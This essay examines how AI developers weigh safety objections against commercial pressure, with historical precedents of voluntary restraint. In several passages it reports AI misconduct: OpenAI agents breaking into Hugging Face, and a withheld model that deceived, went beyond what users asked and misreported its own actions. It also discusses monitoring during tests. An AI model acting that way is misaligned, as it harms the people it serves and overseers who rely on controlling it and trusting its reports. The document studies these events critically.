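Meta's experience also suggests that formal approval does not guarantee safety. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls. Its staff had asked for such controls about two years earlier.

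### A warning dismissed and a model withheld

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and twenty Democratic members of Congress described it in a letter to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

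OpenAI has since built new monitors and run them on a replay of the incident, where they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers already knew what to look for, so monitors built in the spring might have done worse. Even so, the two employees seem to have asked for something that would have helped.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems, said the model was too deceptive. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of how it reported its own actions.

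This is the best example of OpenAI accepting a commercial cost for safety. The company needed a success that autumn, and GPT-6.1 was supposed to power both ChatGPT and Codex. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2, by November, and customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work.

In the spring, the objectors had to persuade executives to slow every launch because of something that had not happened yet. In September, the safety team could show that one model was worse than the last. By then, the break-in had also happened, and Congress was asking about it.

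### What objecting can cost

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the joint appeal to keep models' reasoning readable, and both had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which a petition for slower development popularized.

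OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told reporters each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with METR, but it has not published the details. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then working at Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation with METR.

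The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story about a model that was harder to monitor, and say they never knowingly went outside their jobs in talking to other organisations. Korbak says that "talking to METR was my job" and that the company gave him its reason only verbally. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over monitoring, with what he believed was senior support, and says he removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

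In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that IT had failed to remove it when she asked. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

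The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with an ordinary preference for privacy. OpenAI says it does not object to the researchers' views. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included giving outside auditors access and keeping models easy to monitor. And 394 OpenAI employees had signed the pacing petition, so calling publicly for a slowdown can't by itself have been a firing offence.

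An employee who works closely with outside reviewers has to decide every day what to share, under rules that Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. If the company dismisses people without explaining what they shouldn't have shared, careful colleagues will share less than the rules allow, and evaluators will learn less. That would happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

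OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal power struggle, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

Many objectors leave before anyone dismisses them. Fortune found that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the control of future AI, said when he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* calls her the latest in a string of departing safety leaders. People change jobs for many reasons, so a departure isn't always a protest.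 A researcher at Anthropic, which hired Leike, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the technology.

When employees resign over safety concerns, they can no longer object in launch meetings. If the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will find it easier to agree on a launch.

### When objections succeed

| Decision | What objectors could point to | What giving way would cost | Outcome |
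|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2020–21 | Dangerous answers in tests, distressed users | One customer | Companies parted |
| Meta's companions for minors, 2024 | Staff warnings | Appeal to teenagers | Launched, suspended in 2026 |
| HH update, 2025 | Testers' impressions | An update users preferred | Launched, withdrawn within days |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Measured age errors, failing filters, unanimous advisers | Small expected revenue | Shelved |
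| Monitoring during tests, 2026 | Two employees' warnings | Slower launches | Dismissed until after a break-in |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse test scores than the previous model | A flagship release | Withheld |

The objectors who won had evidence that a colleague could check, such as a transcript, an error rate or a score, while those who lost had mostly experience and judgment. Their judgment turned out to be right about HH and about monitoring, which is a good reason to turn a worry into a required test before the next launch, as OpenAI promised to do with sycophancy after HH.

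How much the company stood to lose mattered at least as much. Replika and the adult mode were both easy to give up. GPT-6.1 was harder to give up, but OpenAI withheld it after a public disaster had made carelessness riskier for the company. Formal authority seems to have mattered less than either factor, because no adviser or board committee is known to have decided any of these cases with a veto.

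Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are probably unrepresentative. Failures become public when someone sues, leaks or resigns. When an employee talks a manager out of a bad idea, neither has much reason to tell a reporter, so objections may succeed more often than the table suggests. Companies also like to publicise their own restraint, as Altman did with the avatar. OpenAI accounts for most of the table partly because so many of its people talk to the press, and a developer whose staff keep quiet could be ignoring more warnings than OpenAI does.

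## Pressure from customers, employees and voters

Managers who overrule their safety staff may still give way to people whose money, skills or votes they need. In the two-firm game, customers can lower s, the business at stake, and employees can raise h, the cost of shipping a disputed feature. Voters can raise h for every firm by electing politicians who will pass a law.

### The "race to the top"

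Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for years that a safety-minded company can do more good by competing than by criticising from outside. He describes a "race to the top", in which rivals will copy the company's precautions to win back customers and recruits if its safer products succeed.

In the game, suppose that customers who admire restraint move business worth r from a firm that ships the companion feature to one that withholds it. If its rival ships, a firm earns 30 + r by withholding and 40 by shipping. If its rival withholds, it earns 50 by withholding and 60 − r by shipping. Withholding is more profitable in both cases once r exceeds 10, a fifth of what each firm earns when neither ships. Customers also have to reward restraint in every round, because the original incentive to ship returns if their goodwill fades after a month.

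Customers can push developers toward safety only if they know which product is safer and rival companies believe that customers chose it for its safety. A company that thinks its users left for a better programming assistant will work on its own assistant rather than on safety.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but did not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant broader access or lose the contract, and it refused. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the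 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic sued, and in March the California court suspended most of the measures (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). The judge later found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear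 the case.

Hours after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, OpenAI announced a deal of its own, which infuriated many ChatGPT users. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's American downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store, from 124th a month earlier.

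The losses were probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of uninstalls, so the 295% doesn't show how many people left. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% that Saturday but were soon only 2% below the previous week's total, which suggests that much of the drop was an ordinary weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude's figures could rise sharply if a small fraction of ChatGPT's users switched. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

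Claude's gains outlasted the news coverage. Apptopia, another app-tracking company, publishes monthly estimates of each chatbot's share of daily US users in briefs such as *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's share reached 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August, when its monthly downloads were 57% below their March high, according to Apptopia. Far fewer new users were arriving than in March, but Claude kept most of its gain in share.

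Little of Claude's growth came from people abandoning ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's customers. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) noted that the whole category grew during the boycott. ChatGPT lost share, but it had been doing so since the previous summer. A customer who installs a second chatbot puts much less pressure on OpenAI than one who cancels.

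### Were buyers rewarding safety?

Claude had been getting better at keeping users before the dispute. The share of users who stopped using the app each month fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. In its March brief, Apptopia attributed the app's success largely to a better product and advertising campaigns, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". That explains February better than March, when Claude's daily users rose 167% in one month and its downloads nearly tripled, according to Apptopia. People probably tried Claude because of the dispute, and many kept using it because they liked the product.

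The case of the food company Goya supports this. In 2020, after its chief executive praised President Trump, opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% but that the increase vanished within three weeks. Enthusiasm for a company's stance may prompt a single purchase, but something else has to explain why a user is still there in July.

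Politics mattered too, and some of the new Claude users were probably siding against the administration more than choosing a safety policy. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a March poll of 1,541 registered voters, 47% sided with Anthropic in the dispute and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The principle at stake was much less partisan. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll, taken just before the contract ended, in which 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even when the government objects.

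Customers would have had trouble choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic on policy alone. OpenAI said the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Few customers had seen the contracts they would have needed to compare the two arrangements.

It is also unclear whether business customers reward safety. Ramp, which manages corporate expenses, can see which AI subscriptions its clients pay for. In February, 24.4% of them paid Anthropic, compared with about 4% a year earlier. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, its economist Ara Kharazian noted that OpenAI's rival programming tool was roughly as good and cheaper, and suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly because of the Pentagon dispute. But the dispute became public only at the very end of February, too late to explain that month's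 growth. By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's clients, 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian listed Claude's outages and rising costs as reasons the lead might not last, and businesses that leave over outages are choosing on reliability rather than safety.

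*Pathways to AGI* (2026) is more favourable, treating the surge in downloads as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics assumed. That seems partly right, since the company defied its government and grew. But refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance didn't make it less pleasant or useful to ordinary users. Their response is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a developer that made its chatbot franker or its agent slower.

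### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI at first yielded to the backlash. Within days, Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also urged the government to reverse its decision on Anthropic. This is the episode's best evidence for a race to the top, because angry customers got Anthropic's competitor to strengthen a promise.

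In May, however, eight companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic. "Lawful" use is a looser standard than Anthropic's two conditions, since a legal weapon or surveillance programme can still violate them.

The Pentagon was also a customer, and it could buy from any company that accepted its terms. Although consumers rewarded Anthropic, the government punished it, and companies that wanted military work learned from that punishment. A race to the top is more plausible when most paying customers want the same precaution, as they do against agents that delete the wrong files.

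### Google's employees and Project Maven

Employees have leverage when a company can't easily replace them. Google's staff used it in 2018, after learning that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

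In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Days later, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. These steps met the protesters' demands for an end to the contract and for a general policy.

Google could afford to agree because the contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first and the company's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion, although executives hoped for much more military work later. Losing machine-learning researchers would have hurt Google more, because they were scarce and any of its competitors would have hired them. The military lost little because other contractors, notably Palantir, continued working on Maven.

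Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Fifteen months later, Google was one of the eight companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

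By then, keeping the pledge would have meant giving up more revenue, because military AI had become a large market that Google's rivals were entering. Power inside the company had also shifted toward management. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It is unclear which change mattered more. But management could repeal the policy employees had won in 2018 on its own, and this time there was no comparable revolt to stop it.

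### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

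The signatories wanted the ability to slow down. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, or threaten to stop work if it refused. The Google employees of 2018 had demanded something their managers could grant or deny, but many managers signed this request themselves, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei.

That makes the statement weak as pressure from employees, since executives lose nothing by endorsing a request to Washington. It may have been more useful for showing whether rivals would join a slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and he hoped developers would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can depend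 on mutual confidence. A public list of senior people from several rivals is one way to build that confidence, though signing a statement requires much less sacrifice than delaying a release.

### A resignation and four days in September

Late on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies were behaving irresponsibly in pursuit of a technology that might become too powerful to control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work. By the next day, the post had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before he would have received his equity.

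On Saturday, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers must control the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz describes this plan as mostly conditional on the whole industry taking part. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

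Several facts count against the view that Coxon's resignation moved four companies in four days. Amodei had supported the ability to slow down well before Coxon left, when he signed the July statement, and he may have begun the essay earlier too. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, gives other reasons for the change in mood. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic had just published a report on users who sought Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Public worry had also been growing as more people used AI and saw what it could do.

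The companies also had a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly endorsing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", rules that protect established companies from competition.

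Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) described a wide debate among people in technology, but no series of chief executives endorsed a slowdown that week. Sharma wrote in general terms about many interconnected crises, while Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives, after the Hugging Face attack and shortly before an election. Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people were listening, but the case that he changed their minds is much weaker.

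### What voters think, and what they voted on

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%, according to Pew figures that Apptopia cites. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* reports that 60% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup poll distrusted AI somewhat or fully. On military AI, the Morning Consult poll found that 79% wanted a person to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Democrats and Republicans equally in favour.

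People can agree with a statement in a poll like this without acting on it. In the same survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute. Respondents also had no clear preference for who should make decisions about AI. The most trusted option, an independent scientific or ethics board, got only 22%, and AI companies and the military got 14% each. Worry doesn't keep people from using the products either. In August, the average American user of the leading chatbot apps, excluding Grok, spent 6.8% more time in them than in July.

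Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

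AI developers and their investors helped pay for both sides of the campaign. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, the best-known industry group. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Transformer reported that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. In its view, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

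These two judgements are compatible. A campaign group can back candidates who were going to win anyway, particularly in a landslide, so its record doesn't prove that it changed any results. But it can still change politicians' expectations. Legislators now have less reason to fear that the industry's money will end their careers if they propose a safety law. The September scramble in Congress, before anyone had voted, also suggests that politicians respond to what they think voters might punish.

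Voters acted most directly on data centres, the buildings that house AI developers' computers. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Their reasons were mostly bills, water and pollution. Such votes may make computing power more expensive for every developer, careful or reckless, but they give no company a reason to change how its chatbot behaves.

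### When campaigns move companies

Research on older industries helps to explain why some of these efforts worked better than others. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990 and compared each company's share price movement with what the wider market would predict. Share prices fell more when the protests concerned important groups such as workers or consumers, and when newspapers covered the protests heavily. They fell less when the press had already covered the company heavily, probably because investors had other information to weigh against the protesters' claims.

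*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined when companies give in to boycotts. Media attention again helped the activists, and companies whose sales or reputation had already been falling were more likely to concede. Managers worry about sales lost to the boycott and about how the coverage will affect the company's image among investors, business partners and recruits.

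OpenAI's quick amendment of its Pentagon contract fits this pattern. The boycott was tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience, but it got heavy press coverage and targeted a product whose market share had been declining for months. The research also suggests limits to this kind of pressure. OpenAI has no public share price that a protest could affect, and reporters write about frontier developers every day, so investors learn less from one more critical story than they would from one about an obscure manufacturer. The protests King and Soule studied also took place before social media, which has made boycotts easier to start and perhaps easier to ignore.

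Advocates should therefore prefer a specific demand that the company can meet quickly, such as "Don't let your chatbot flirt with children," and make it when the company is already in difficulty. If they make a general request to be more responsible, neither customers nor reporters can tell when the company has complied.

### Do warnings feed the race?

Some critics think that safety advocacy makes matters worse, because warning that a technology could end humanity also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and some people who hear this will want to own it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. More cynical critics regard the warnings as marketing.

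Altman's account is plausible for the 2010s, when few investors had heard of AGI. By 2026, developers' products and revenue demonstrated AI's power better than any warning could. The marketing theory also fits poorly with events in September, when AI stocks fell after the executives called for a slowdown, according to Martin. Coxon answered the charge by telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

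The objection is stronger when the audience is a government. Someone who hears that AI will decide the balance of power may conclude that their country must build it first. In the Morning Consult poll, 48% of Republicans said the United States must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries. Warning about an intelligence explosion carries this risk, but warning about flattery doesn't, because countries don't compete to build sycophantic chatbots.

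## Voluntary restraint in earlier technologies

Voluntary restraint means holding back a profitable or useful technology when no law requires it. Its history is more mixed than many people in technology assume. They expect that somebody will always build whatever is possible and profitable, so restraint can only delay it a little. Scientists have paused their own experiments, and companies have paid inspectors to criticise them, but other promises of this kind collapsed within weeks.

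### How often people hold back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that not building a dangerous machine is a "basic and obvious" option that deserves at least some consideration. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for historical cases in which people gave up large potential gains from a technology because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

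Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which still need much more investigation. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas writes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

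People tend to underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that exists is much easier to remember than one that nobody built. Some abandoned projects left no public records. In other cases, people later assume the technology would never have worked, even if its developers gave it up because of the risk.

Lists of restraint can also overstate it, because they may include projects that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. In some other cases, there was little incentive to proceed. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect that money, and few generals had a use for Teller's bomb.

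These collections show that restraint sometimes happens, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of the tempting technologies that people went ahead with. Looking closely at a few cases can help show what makes restraint last.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that neutrons could split uranium. One of them, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject in case Nazi Germany used their results to build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

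The next question was whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. Only two groups were then doing the necessary experiment, one at Columbia and the other under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. By mid-March, both had found that splitting uranium released some neutrons. The French group published its results. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority of his group at Columbia and asked *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

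Szilard's plan let scientists delay publication without losing credit for their discoveries. They would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but hold off printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Szilard argued that if Columbia stopped publishing, Joliot would have to join, because Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's.

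By early April, leading British physicists had agreed to the secrecy pact, and so had Niels Bohr, despite doubts. The editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also supported it. Joliot's team refused. They believed in open science and expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. If others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken news report also led them to believe that an American group had already announced the key result.

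*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account, gives a simpler reason: an American letter, submitted before everyone had joined the agreement, had appeared in *Physical Review*. In both accounts, the French believed the other side was already publishing.

Joliot's refusal ended the plan. On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

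The physicists tried again during the war, and this time they succeeded. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after September 1939. In the United States, which was still neutral, an admiral attending a government committee on uranium suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for building a reactor. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it.

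In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a crucial step towards making plutonium without realising its connection to fission. Several colleagues protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Journals would eventually publish any withheld papers, with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, with no government involvement.

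German troops were defeating France at the time, which persuaded people who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier. Breit also needed agreement only from the editors, not from every laboratory, and any violation would be visible in print. Secrecy still had a drawback, because Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from American journals and guessed why.

The physicists withheld publications but continued their research. Their secrecy helped one side win a race to build the bomb, so it is a poor precedent for persuading everyone to slow down.

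### The recombinant-DNA pause

In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. The group worried most about experiments that used DNA from animal tumour viruses or gave bacteria new toxins or drug resistance. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' efforts in 1939, but the biologists asked for more, since the physicists had gone on experimenting.

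Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone observed the pause in recombinant DNA experiments, although many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. But a biologist who cheated would have had trouble benefiting, because claiming credit for a forbidden experiment meant publishing it.

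The pause was also short. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued its own guidelines the following year. Laboratories that broke them risked losing their grants. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to comply, but generally did.

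Berg recalls that participants had a stake in letting the science move forward and did not want others to set the rules. They also acted before much money was involved. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how the same early experiment that worried biologists attracted entrepreneurs. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the gene for insulin admitted using a piece of DNA the NIH had not yet certified.

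The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with it without any documented harm to public health. By 1977, the controversy had made him unsure whether he would call for a pause again. "I don't know what I would answer," he told an interviewer, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Critics of pauses can fairly point to the lost time, though nobody had this evidence of safety in 1974, and funders relaxed their rules as it accumulated.

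In 2004, Berg doubted that the same method would settle newer disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. He wrote that economic self-interest affected many of these disputes and that people disagreed about ethics as well as danger. In 1974, by contrast, scientists had raised the alarm and agreed on a plan before lasting opposition could form.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed, but they did not appoint anyone to decide when those conditions had been met.

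In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists in the United States had known about or suspected his plans, and none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. A group of researchers that included Berg called on governments to declare a moratorium of perhaps five years, because a statement by scientists had not been enough.

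He Jiankui's experiment shows how one person can break a norm that nearly everyone else accepts, especially when working in secret. The norm may still have had an effect, since many laboratories had the tools to do the same and no births from other groups had come to light by 2025. But most scientists also had little to gain, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, which keeps the market for editing small. That could change. In 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, while organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

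### Did safety sell cars?

Companies that hold back can lose customers as well as credit. In 1956, Ford advertised stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce crash injuries, and offered seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras. Chevrolet sold more cars that year, and car executives long cited this as proof that customers don't reward safety.

The evidence for that lesson is poor. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, and American car production fell by about a quarter in 1956 after a record year. Ford had no equivalent of an A/B test to compare buyers who saw the safety advertisements with similar buyers who didn't. By some accounts, early orders for seat belts exceeded the supply, and Ford dropped the theme partly because executives at General Motors objected that talk of crashes would put people off driving.

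The industry did little more to market safety for a decade, whether or not it could have sold cars. In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the industry's designs. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal standards soon required every manufacturer to fit seat belts. In the two-firm game, this requirement reduced s, the business at stake, because a buyer who disliked belts could not get a new car without them from a rival. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have since fallen by about three quarters, although better roads and medical care also contributed.

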